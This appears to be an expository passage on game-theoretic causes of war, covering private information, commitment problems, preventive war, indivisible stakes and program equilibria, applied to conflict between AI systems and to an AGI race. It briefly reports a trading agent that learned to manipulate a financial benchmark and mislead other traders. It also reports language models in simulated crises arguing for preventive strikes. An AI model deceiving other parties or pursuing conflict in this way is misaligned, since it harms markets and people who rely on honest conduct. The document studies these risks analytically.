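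Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous, because what one side can expect from a war depends on information that only the other side has. Suppose that both sides know what war would cost each of them, but each side alone knows its own strength. Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the combined costs of war reach a threshold. That threshold is the chance of victory that the strongest possible A would expect against a B of unknown strength, plus the chance that the strongest possible B would expect against an A of unknown strength, minus 1.

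For example, suppose each side is equally likely to have a strong or a weak army. A strong army beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equal armies have even odds. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The threshold is therefore 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong side expects 0.55 from fighting, and no procedure can guarantee both sides that much. Nor can a procedure reserve the larger share for strong sides, because weak ones would claim to be strong. If war costs each side 0.15, an equal split is enough to prevent it. Fey and Ramsay note that an outside power could also cover the shortfall with a subsidy, which would have to be 0.1 in the first case.

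In the 2020 research agenda, Clifton uses this result to describe when AI systems with private information could settle peacefully. The settlement would have to give each system at least what the strongest possible version of that system could expect from a conflict. Clifton doubts the assumptions that both parties begin with the same beliefs about how strong each is likely to be and agree on how their strengths determine the odds of winning. If they disagree, they may have to bargain over these questions first, and that bargaining could fail in the same way. A third party could provide estimates from public data, but both sides would have to trust it. The parties' costs of conflict are also likely to be private, and Clifton thinks it may be especially unrealistic to assume shared initial beliefs about them.

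### Disagreement on the same evidence

Fearon adopts the economist John Harsanyi's assumption of a common prior, which means that agents would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Fearon considers three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Their leaders may be carried away by emotion, their analysts may reach different conclusions because war is so complex, or each government may know something the other does not. Only the last counts as a disagreement between fully rational states. Analysts who draw different conclusions from the same evidence show bounded rationality, a limited ability to work out what the evidence implies.

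Fearon does not claim that this kind of disagreement is rare. If private information about strength often mattered, a government that met unexpected resistance in a crisis should conclude that its opponent was stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way, though they often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that bounded rationality may explain more disagreements about strength than private information does.

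Other political scientists have built models without a common prior. In Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's 2004 model, two nations start with different beliefs about who would win. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accepted that such models are mathematically consistent but rejected the argument that assuming a common prior was too limiting. Smith and Stam (2006) replied that they were justified in dropping the assumption. In their model, divergent beliefs are one of the fundamental potential causes of war.

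This dispute matters because different priors can remove every settlement both sides would accept. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own at b. A will accept no less than a − cA, and B no less than b − cB. A settlement that both prefer to war exists only if their combined overconfidence, a + b − 1, is smaller than the combined cost of fighting, cA + cB. If each side gives itself a 65 percent chance and war costs each 0.1, the overconfidence is 0.3, the combined cost is 0.2, and they fight. Verified disclosure would not help if both sides had already seen all the same evidence.

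### Whether AI systems would share priors

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Clifton considers AI systems that different developers build and deploy separately. Even if the developers agree on what their systems should jointly aim for, they have to coordinate on the systems' priors.

Current language models offer some indirect evidence, because two models that make the same mistakes probably share some starting assumptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. One likely reason is that developers train these models on much of the same internet text. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026), models supplied prior estimates for statistical regressions. The errors of Claude and Gemini models correlated at about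 0.96, partly because the models shared one systematic mistake.

Other results show more disagreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reported that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for repeated answers from the same model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that copies of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that the reasoning each copy happens to produce can make their stated probabilities differ. More capable models may disagree less, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

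Shared errors do not prevent a settlement. If A and B both overestimate A's chance of winning by 0.1, B concedes more than it needed to, but they have no reason to fight. Errors can lead to conflict when each side overestimates its own chances. Forecasting questions and regressions do not test whether systems make such errors, and systems that learn from their own developers' confidential data might still disagree about a contest between them. How much disagreement is safe depends on how much value fighting would destroy. If it would destroy little, even a small difference in priors can rule out a settlement.

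### Information asymmetry between AI agents

Hammond and colleagues, in their 2025 report on multi-agent risks, use "information asymmetry" for any situation in which agents have different information that bears on what they do together. This is broader than Fearon's problem because it includes agents with the same goal, which can fail because they have too little time, or too narrow a channel, to exchange what they know. They expect that, as AI systems improve, such limits will matter less than the strategic reasons for keeping secrets. They describe the same bargaining trade-off as Fearon, in which demanding more risks refusal.

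They also warn that AI agents may learn to mislead one another because they benefit from it. In one experiment they cite, a trading agent trained to maximize its profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market. Some remedies from human markets could still work. For example, a buyer who cannot trust a used-car seller can hire an inspector, and AI agents might use similar services.

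Private information can help one side get a better deal without causing a failure in Fearon's sense. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI supplier bargains with an AI purchaser, sometimes with privileged information about the purchaser's position. The experimenters measured how much of the gains from trade the supplier captured. A purchaser who gets a bad price loses something to the supplier, but the two still make a deal. In the earlier example, an A that could see B's cost would demand 0.85 from a reluctant B and 0.55 from a resolute one, and would never have to fight. The reluctant B keeps its cost secret because it would lose by this.

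### How much chance explains

Gartzke objects in *War Is in the Error Term* that secrets and reasons to bluff are not enough to produce a war. A takes what it knows about B into account in its demand, so those facts cannot explain why bargaining failed, and facts A does not know cannot affect what it demands. War then depends on whether A happened to guess too high or too low. Gartzke compares a state to an archer who aims well on average but cannot control where each arrow lands.

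Gartzke illustrates this with the $100 game, in which war costs A $20 and only B knows its own cost. He says A should aim its demand at the average B, which makes war and peace equally likely. But A can usually do better by demanding less. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. A would demand $75 if it aimed at the average B, but its best demand by Fearon's formula is $65, which leads to war 30 percent of the time. If A's own cost rises to $40, its best demand falls to $55 and the risk of war to 10 percent.

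Chance still decides which disputes end in war, but the odds depend on factors that researchers can study and perhaps change. Gartzke sees promise in research on signaling, because states that communicate more credibly should need to fight less often. Researchers could likewise try to lower the odds of conflict between AI systems without being able to predict any particular conflict.

### Wars that outlast the uncertainty

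Fighting reveals how strong and determined each side is, so a war caused by private information should end once the two sides have learned this about each other. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that private information is therefore a poor explanation for long wars. Drawing on Fearon's later work, he observes that after a few years the two sides in a civil war usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The objection is weaker for wars between states, which are usually shorter. The 78 between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted at least five years. Private information may also explain why a long war began, as Powell accepts, even if it does not explain why the war continued.

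Powell's other objection is that in the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its rival would accept would always concede it, however much that was, because a settlement saves the cost of war. Powell thinks this misdescribes the 1930s, when better information brought war closer. Britain was unsure in 1938 how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By August 1939 it was much surer, and less willing to give way. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

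One possible reply is that Germany was the uncertain side. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler could reasonably have doubted that it would fight for Poland. Powell agrees that this fits the events of 1939, but he finds it much harder to explain in this way why Germany planned an all-out air offensive and an invasion of Britain in the summer of 1940. He argues that commitment problems can help explain such cases, either alongside private information or as the main cause.

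## Commitment problems, shifting power and indivisible stakes

Two states that know everything about each other's strength, costs and aims, and agree about who would probably win a war, can still fight one if they face a commitment problem. Fearon describes three situations that create this problem: one side may do better by attacking first, the balance of power may be about to shift, or the states may be bargaining over something that is itself a source of power.

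In these three situations, a promise of restraint is not credible because the side that makes it would gain by breaking it. The usual explanation for mistrust between states is that motives are hidden or changeable, but here each side knows exactly what the other wants and neither side's aims ever change.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon begins with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but both would rather live in peace than fight a gunfight. Without a sheriff, however, neither can trust the other to keep an agreement to leave each other alone. The threat of later retaliation often makes people who deal with each other repeatedly keep their agreements, but it does not deter a gunslinger who can kill the other by attacking first.

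Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and ps A's chance of winning if B attacks first. A will keep to a settlement that gives it a share x only if x is larger than pf − cA. B will keep to it only if 1 − x is larger than 1 − ps − cB, which means that x must be smaller than ps + cB. Neither side would therefore break a settlement in which x lies between pf − cA and ps + cB. If the advantage of striking first, pf − ps, is larger than the combined cost of war, cA + cB, no settlement is stable.

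Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each wins 65 percent of the time if it attacks first (pf = 0.65) and 35 percent of the time if the other side does (ps = 0.35). If each side loses 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins, a surprise attack is worth 0.55 to the attacker. Neither side will keep to a settlement that gives it less than 0.55, and they cannot both get that much. If both attack at once, each has even odds and expects only 0.4, so both would have done better with an even split, just as both prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma would have done better by staying silent. If each side lost 0.2 from fighting, a surprise attack would be worth 0.45 and the even split would hold.

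People also use "offensive advantage" to mean that attacking takes fewer resources than defending. This narrows the range of stable settlements but cannot eliminate it as long as attacking takes some resources. An AI tool that only reduces the resources needed for cyberattacks is therefore less dangerous, in this respect, than one that lets whoever attacks first disable the other side's defenses. New weapons might also make total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemates rarer, and states that care mostly about survival may then find war less attractive.

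Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. Many European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but he finds none who reasoned that one side would attack regardless of any agreement. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of stable settlements, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. In 1914, a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

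### Preventive war

In a preventive war, a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". The usual explanation is that the declining state expects its rival to attack later and would rather fight while it is still strong. Fearon finds this explanation incomplete, because war will still be costly once the rival is stronger, so the rival should prefer to bargain even then. In the meantime, the rival has good reason to offer concessions that would prevent an attack.

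To find out when such concessions fail, Fearon repeats the bargaining over an endless series of periods. Each period has a stake worth 1, such as a year's income from a territory. A demands a share of it, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole stake in that period and every later one. The war costs A a one-time amount cA and B a one-time amount cB. Both states value a gain one period away at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1. All the stakes together are therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

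A would win a war in the first period with probability p1, and in any later period with a higher probability, p2. Both states know this. One can work out what B will do by starting from the second period:

- Once A is strong, B could get (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB by fighting. A demands p2 + cB(1 − δ) in every period, which leaves B exactly that much, and B accepts.
- In the first period, the most that A can give B is the whole stake, worth 1. So the most that B can get by keeping the peace is 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB].
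- If B fights in the first period, it gets (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB.

B attacks if fighting at once is worth more than the best peace it could have. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and simplifying gives the condition

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

B therefore attacks if it expects to lose too much power relative to its cost of war.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the stakes are worth 10 in total. A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and B's cost of war is 2.

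| What B does | What B can expect |
|---|---|
| Fights in the first period | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| Waits, and gets the whole first stake | 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 − 2) = 1.9 |

B attacks, though both states would prefer some permanent divisions to war. If war also costs A 2, A can expect 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 from fighting in the first period, while an even split in every period would be worth 5 to each state. But from the second period on, A could demand 0.9 of the stake instead of half, and B would accept because fighting would then be worth only 1 to it. B foresees this, so it does not believe A's promise to keep taking only half.

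B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting rather than accepting the larger demand, A would not make that demand, and B would have no reason to attack early.

B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was strong, not because it expects A to attack. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the world's oil could have bargained for higher prices, whatever its leader's intentions.

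German and Austrian leaders had a similar fear in 1914. They thought a stronger Russia would support the Slavic peoples in the Balkans more aggressively and so endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone would have known it had no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not conclude that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and the fear made them more willing to risk being wrong.

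The model allows two ways to avoid war. One is for A to pay B in advance. B could get 4 from war and can expect 0.9 from the later periods of peace, so it would need 3.1 in the first period to agree not to fight, but the first stake is worth only 1. If A could borrow against its future gains and pay the 3.1 at once, both would do better than by fighting. The war therefore also depends on a limit to what a weak but rising state can pay.

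The other way to prevent war is for A to give up some of its future strength. In the example, B would not attack if A's chance of winning rose to only 0.46. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Humans and AI systems might seek a similar bargain over how far the systems may improve themselves.

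### Bargaining over sources of power

States often fight over things that would make them stronger, such as the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. Conceding such a thing creates the same problem as an expected shift in power, because the side that receives it can use its new strength to demand more. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon attributes the refusal to Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands, though an outsider might have thought the islands were an indivisible stake.

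This explanation applies less often than it first seems. Fearon found that war follows only if even the smallest possible transfer of territory causes a sudden jump in one side's chance of winning. Transferring a mountain pass or a river crossing can cause such a jump. If strength instead rises smoothly with territory, the weaker side concedes a little at a time. It is just willing to accept each demand rather than fight, so there is no war, though it may end up with very little.

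AI developers and AI systems may bargain over computing power, which is also a source of strength. Chips come in small units, so one side could concede them gradually. But a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, changes hands all at once, as does a password that opens an entire network. If the bargaining model is right, weights and passwords like these are more dangerous to bargain over than chips.

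### Powell's general condition

Powell argues that all three of Fearon's commitment problems have the same underlying cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Let V be the total value of what is at stake, now and in the future. By fighting in period t, the rising side could secure M1(t) of this value and the declining side could secure M2(t). Fighting destroys some of the value, so M1(t) and M2(t) add up to less than V. The difference is the bargaining surplus, which the two sides save by not fighting.

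To prevent an attack, the rising side must offer its rival at least M2(t). It can give up the whole of the current stake. But it cannot credibly promise to accept less than M1(t + 1) for itself from the next period on, because by then it could get that much by fighting. The declining side can therefore count on at most V − δM1(t + 1), and it fights if M2(t) is larger. Rearranging this gives Powell's condition:

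δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > V − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

War follows when the rising side's power grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus.

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. In the numerical example, V is 10, and fighting would secure 4 for B in the first period. It would secure 2 for A in the first period and 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 in the second. The shift, 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, is smaller than the surplus, 10 − (4 + 2) = 4, so the condition does not hold, yet B attacks.

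B attacks because, in Fearon's model, A makes all the demands. Once A is strong, it takes the entire surplus and gets 9, compared with the 5 it could secure by fighting. If B made the offers, it would give A only 5 after the shift and keep 5. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to B, so B would not attack.

How large a shift can be without causing war thus depends on who will have more bargaining power in later negotiations. When A makes the demands, B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to more than about 0.47. When B makes the offers, it attacks only if A's chance will rise above about 0.87. The shifts that meet Powell's condition are those that lead to war however the two sides divide the surplus.

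It also yields a rule for patient states, which value the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake, they fight when the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than d/(1 − d) in a single period. This threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of the stake, and about 5.3 points if it destroys 5 percent. If war destroys half of the stake or more, no shift is large enough.

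The same threshold applies to the other two commitment problems. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power toward the rival. If the advantage of striking first is larger than d/(1 − d), no settlement is stable. Likewise, strategic territory is sure to cause a war between patient states only if it changes the odds by at least about that much.

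Krainin (2015) showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slower shifts can also lead to war, sometimes after a delay, if they continue for long enough. Suppose that δ is 0.99, that the stakes are worth 1 per period and therefore 100 in total, and that war costs each side 10. A's chance of winning starts at 0.4 and rises by 5 points per period. In one period, the shift in power is less than 5 and the surplus is 20, so Powell's condition does not hold. After five periods, however, A could secure 55 by fighting. If B keeps the peace until then, it can get at most everything at stake in those five periods, worth about 4.9, and 45 afterward, worth about 42.8 at the start. That total of about 47.7 is less than the 50 B could get by fighting in the first period, so the peace cannot last all five periods.

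Powell describes another commitment problem, which does not require a shift in power. A state may have to spend heavily on its military in every period to deter an attack, and fighting might remove the threat and end the expense. When δ is 0.9, spending 0.2 per period forever costs as much as a single payment of 2, so a war that costs less than 2 may look attractive. President Eisenhower seems to have considered this argument in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. The two sides could save the money by disarming if each could trust the other to stay disarmed.

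### When AI changes the balance quickly

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. If superintelligence gave its owner near-certain victory, the shift in power could easily be larger than anything the owner could offer in compensation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash distinguish between starting such a war to secure the advantages of AGI for oneself and starting it to deny them to a rival. Only the second motive fits Fearon's account of preventive war.

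Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power this much. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects differing views on how dangerous the race is, and Fearon's is among the more skeptical. He argues that a state with nuclear weapons is very hard to invade, however far it falls behind in other ways. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure. AGI would change this only if it made possible either a near-perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons in new places. Building the factories and training the forces for new weapons would also take time.

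In the model's terms, Fearon expects A's chance of winning to rise only a little when a rival's vital interests are at stake, and the cost of war to remain enormous. If so, preventive war makes no sense. He is more worried that each side might fear the other was about to strike first in an intense crisis. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a state might attack to prevent a shift in power that would never have happened.

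Policymakers' beliefs could also reduce the danger of preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and so may see no reason to start such a war. They would be much more likely to risk one if they could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

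*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage in AI. It finds that this would be hard if adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and want to use it against them, but that the prospects are better if they are unsure. The numerical example shows why. B attacks if it is certain that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but B waits if it thinks the probability of that rise is less than about 22 percent and expects no change otherwise. Reassurance can therefore prevent an attack by bringing B's estimate below that level, even if some doubt remains.

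When the rivals are AI systems, nuclear weapons may not protect the weaker one, and a single upgrade could change the odds considerably. AI systems might also negotiate much faster than governments, and could agree on new terms many times while one of them grew stronger, so that power would shift only slightly between rounds. Krainin's result suggests that such frequent bargaining would not be enough to prevent war, because a declining system that looks far enough ahead would still see that it was better off fighting early.

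A system could try to solve the problem by making its commitments verifiable, for example through code that its rival can read. But Clifton warns in the 2022 taxonomy that designing a more transparent successor may be slow and difficult. A system that stopped to do this could fall behind its rivals. This is most likely when several systems are developing at once and none is yet very advanced.

Some evidence suggests that current language models reason about shifts in power much as Fearon's states do. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game that involved a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But the experimenters had written much of this reasoning into the scenario. One model, playing the rising power, noted that its instructions explicitly said the opportunity might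 not come again. The result shows that models will follow the logic of preventive war when a situation is described to them in those terms. It would be stronger evidence if the models had recognized that logic themselves.

### Indivisible stakes

Some stakes seem impossible to share. Suppose A and B both claim a holy site worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 15, so A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Avoiding war would leave a bargaining surplus of 30, but the two sides can't share it if the whole site must go to one of them, because the other would get nothing and would rather fight.

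Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes prevent a settlement in many disputes, since one side can usually compensate the other with payments or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If nothing else works, the two sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to distribute construction contracts among their families.

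States often fail to find such compromises. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone proposed letting the candidates alternate. Alternating would have violated too many conventions to be acceptable at home. Nationalism has likewise made land harder to trade than it was when kings bought and sold it. Fearon concludes that when a stake is indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the stake.

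Some scholars think indivisible stakes matter more than this. Powell mentions Ron Hassner's argument that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Stacie Goddard's argument that territory can come to seem indivisible because of how the two sides justify their claims while bargaining. Powell thinks it is worth studying whether states bargain harder over such things, but he denies that indivisibility explains war, even when a stake really cannot be divided.

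### A lottery instead of a war

Powell's reason is that war over an indivisible stake is already a kind of lottery, and an expensive one. The two sides could hold a free lottery with the same odds. If A gets the holy site with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, each saves its cost of war:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expects from war | 45 | 25 |
| Expects from the draw | 60 | 40 |
| Would gain by fighting after losing the draw | 45 | 25 |

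As the last row shows, B has nothing if it loses the draw, but it could still expect 25 from fighting. A would have even more reason to fight if it lost. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. He classifies indivisible stakes as a commitment problem because there is a settlement that both sides prefer to war, but they cannot trust each other to keep it.

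The lottery also makes Fearon's assumption about risk unnecessary. The two gamblers in the $100 game could find no division that both preferred to war, which was worth 0.3 to each, but a coin toss for the whole $100 would be worth 0.5 to each. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out. Two risk-seeking AI agents would therefore also have a peaceful alternative to fighting, as long as the loser accepted the result.

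Clifton's 2022 taxonomy follows Powell only in part. The main text uses a lottery for a holy site as an example of the inability to commit, but the full list in the appendix has a separate entry for "indivisibility and inability to randomize". Clifton relies on a theorem that if agents can make their commitments conditional on each other's and can also act on a shared random draw, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Without the random draw, they may fail to reach such an outcome even if their commitments are perfectly reliable, because the only fair way to assign an indivisible stake is by chance.

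This is a logical gap in Powell's argument, but it should rarely matter for AI agents, which can easily produce random numbers together. For example, each can send the other an encrypted number, reveal the key once both numbers have arrived, and use the sum to pick the winner. An agent that sees it is about to lose could refuse to reveal its key, but that is again a commitment problem. The gap would matter more for agents that object to the lottery itself, as believers might object to drawing lots for a holy site.

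### Simulated conflict

A lottery needs odds that both sides accept. In the 2020 research agenda, Clifton suggests that two countries might settle a territorial dispute through simulated conflict, using "a mutually trusted war-simulator". After many simulated wars, the countries run the simulator once more and give the territory to the winner, so if country A won 60 percent of the earlier runs, it has a 60 percent chance of getting the territory.

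It is unclear whether anyone could build such a simulator. In her own essay in the 2025 collection, Kreps hopes that AGI could provide a "shared simulation environment" in which rivals explore how a crisis might unfold. She expects that governments and companies would build separate simulators and agree on common formats and testing methods. She aims to prevent leaders from misreading one another, which requires less trust than letting a simulator decide who gets a territory.

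Fearon's essay in the same collection gives reasons for doubt. Military forecasts usually concern events that have never happened, so there are no results to test them against. A simulation must rely on many simplifying assumptions. Even if AGI improved the simulation, people would find it very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

The simulator does not have to be exactly right, however. In the example, both sides prefer a draw to war as long as A's chance in the draw is between 0.45 and 0.75, so the simulator could be off by almost 15 percentage points in either direction without making either side prefer war. The two sides can tolerate more error when the costs of war are higher.

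Bias is a more serious problem than inaccuracy. The simulator would depend on private information about each side's forces, which each side has a reason to distort. A side with much better AI could also hide a bias in the program that the weaker side could not find.

Simulated conflict is most plausible for narrow contests between software agents. Two agents competing to control a computer network could fight thousands of times on a copy of it, and the results would show how often each wins. Nobody can run such a test for a war between great powers, or for a conflict between AI systems that involves factories, armies and human allies.

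Even a perfect simulator would leave B with 25 to gain by fighting after a lost draw. To prevent this, each side could deposit something valuable with a third party, which would keep the deposit if that side refused to accept the result. B's deposit would have to be worth more than 25 and A's more than 45. AI agents that do business under human law could use a bank or a court. For AI systems strong enough to defy the courts, as for states, there may be no third party able to hold on to the deposit.

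## What mutual transparency could remove

Software agents might avoid private information and commitment problems through mutual transparency, the ability to inspect and verify each other's code, goals or plans. Game theorists have proved versions of this claim, but their theorems assume much more than the ability to read a rival's code.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Howard introduced the idea in 1988, according to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2011). Tennenholtz developed it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's best-known program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects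 otherwise.

Suppose the two robbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma both submit a program that stays silent if the other program's text matches its own and confesses otherwise. The texts match, so both stay silent and serve two years. If one robber submits anything else, the other's program confesses, and the robber who switched serves at least five years. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Two programs that always confess are also an equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

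The same method works on Fearon's commitment problems. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, an even split was worth 0.5 to each side, a surprise attack was worth 0.55 to the attacker, and a fight in which both attacked at once was worth 0.4 to each. If each side hands control to a program that keeps the peace only with an exact copy of itself, neither side can surprise the other. A side that submits an attacking program instead is attacked at the same time and gets 0.4, so both prefer the split.

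In the example of preventive war, B attacked because it did not believe that A would keep taking only half once A was strong. If B could read a program that made A take half in every period, B would expect 5 from peace and 4 from war, so it would not attack. This works only if the program still controls A after the balance of power has shifted, when A would gain by replacing it.

Exact matching is a poor basis for peace in practice. Two developers who both want to cooperate but write their programs separately will produce different texts, and a single extra space or an update to one side's software would be enough to make both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

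### Programs that judge behavior instead of text

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one repair, a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The wording of the other program no longer matters. FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because a sound proof system proves only true statements, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

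Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though what each has to prove depends on what the other can prove. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

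Real programs cannot search forever, so later researchers studied versions that look only for proofs up to a certain length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof checker Lean to verify what many such programs do when they meet. Two copies of DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. But two copies of CupodBot defect, because Löb's theorem applies equally to defection and each finds a proof that the other will defect.

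DupocBot defects against CupodBot, and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they must take opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Two programs that each cooperate with some opponents can therefore read each other's code in full and still fail to reach mutual cooperation.

These searches are also far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved how the programs would behave rather than running them. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code, and the three best entries ignored the code and played at random.

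Another repair uses simulation. If each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes, because every simulation contains another simulation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a solution that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1 percent, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and each simulation above it copies that answer. A robber who submits "always confess" against this program goes free 1 percent of the time and otherwise serves five years, for an average of 4.95 years, which is much worse than the two years for cooperating.

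### The folk theorem for conditional commitments

Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version for two players in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper published in revised form in 2010. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, a lawyer or a contract, which selects an action after seeing the other player's device.

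The theorem covers any finite game between two players who know each other's options and payoffs. For every such game, there is a set of commitment devices that makes each outcome, or lottery over outcomes, an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. The devices are voluntary, meaning that either player can decline to commit and play the original game.

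The lotteries matter because some good outcomes require the players to do different things. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If each firm randomizes separately, their highest equal expected payoff is about 2.8 each. If their devices toss a shared coin to decide who enters, each can expect 5.

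Lotteries also deal with indivisible stakes. In the earlier dispute over a holy site, both sides preferred a lottery to war, but the loser had reason to fight after the draw. Devices that run the draw and control the loser's actions would remove this problem. If the theorem's conditions hold, conditional commitments can therefore remove two of Fearon's three causes.

Those conditions are demanding. Each device must be able to read the other and must control what its owner does. It must also select a definite action against every device it could meet, which rules out some natural promises. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The two sides must also choose matching devices, because commitments can clash even when both sides can read them. If they name different lotteries, each falls back on punishing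 the other, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction requires "substantial coordination".

### Unraveling

Kalai and colleagues also assume that neither side has private information. Transparency may help when this assumption fails, because an agent that can prove what it knows doesn't have to rely on claims the other side can't verify. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that the ability to prove private information can be enough to make parties reveal all of it, an effect known as unraveling.

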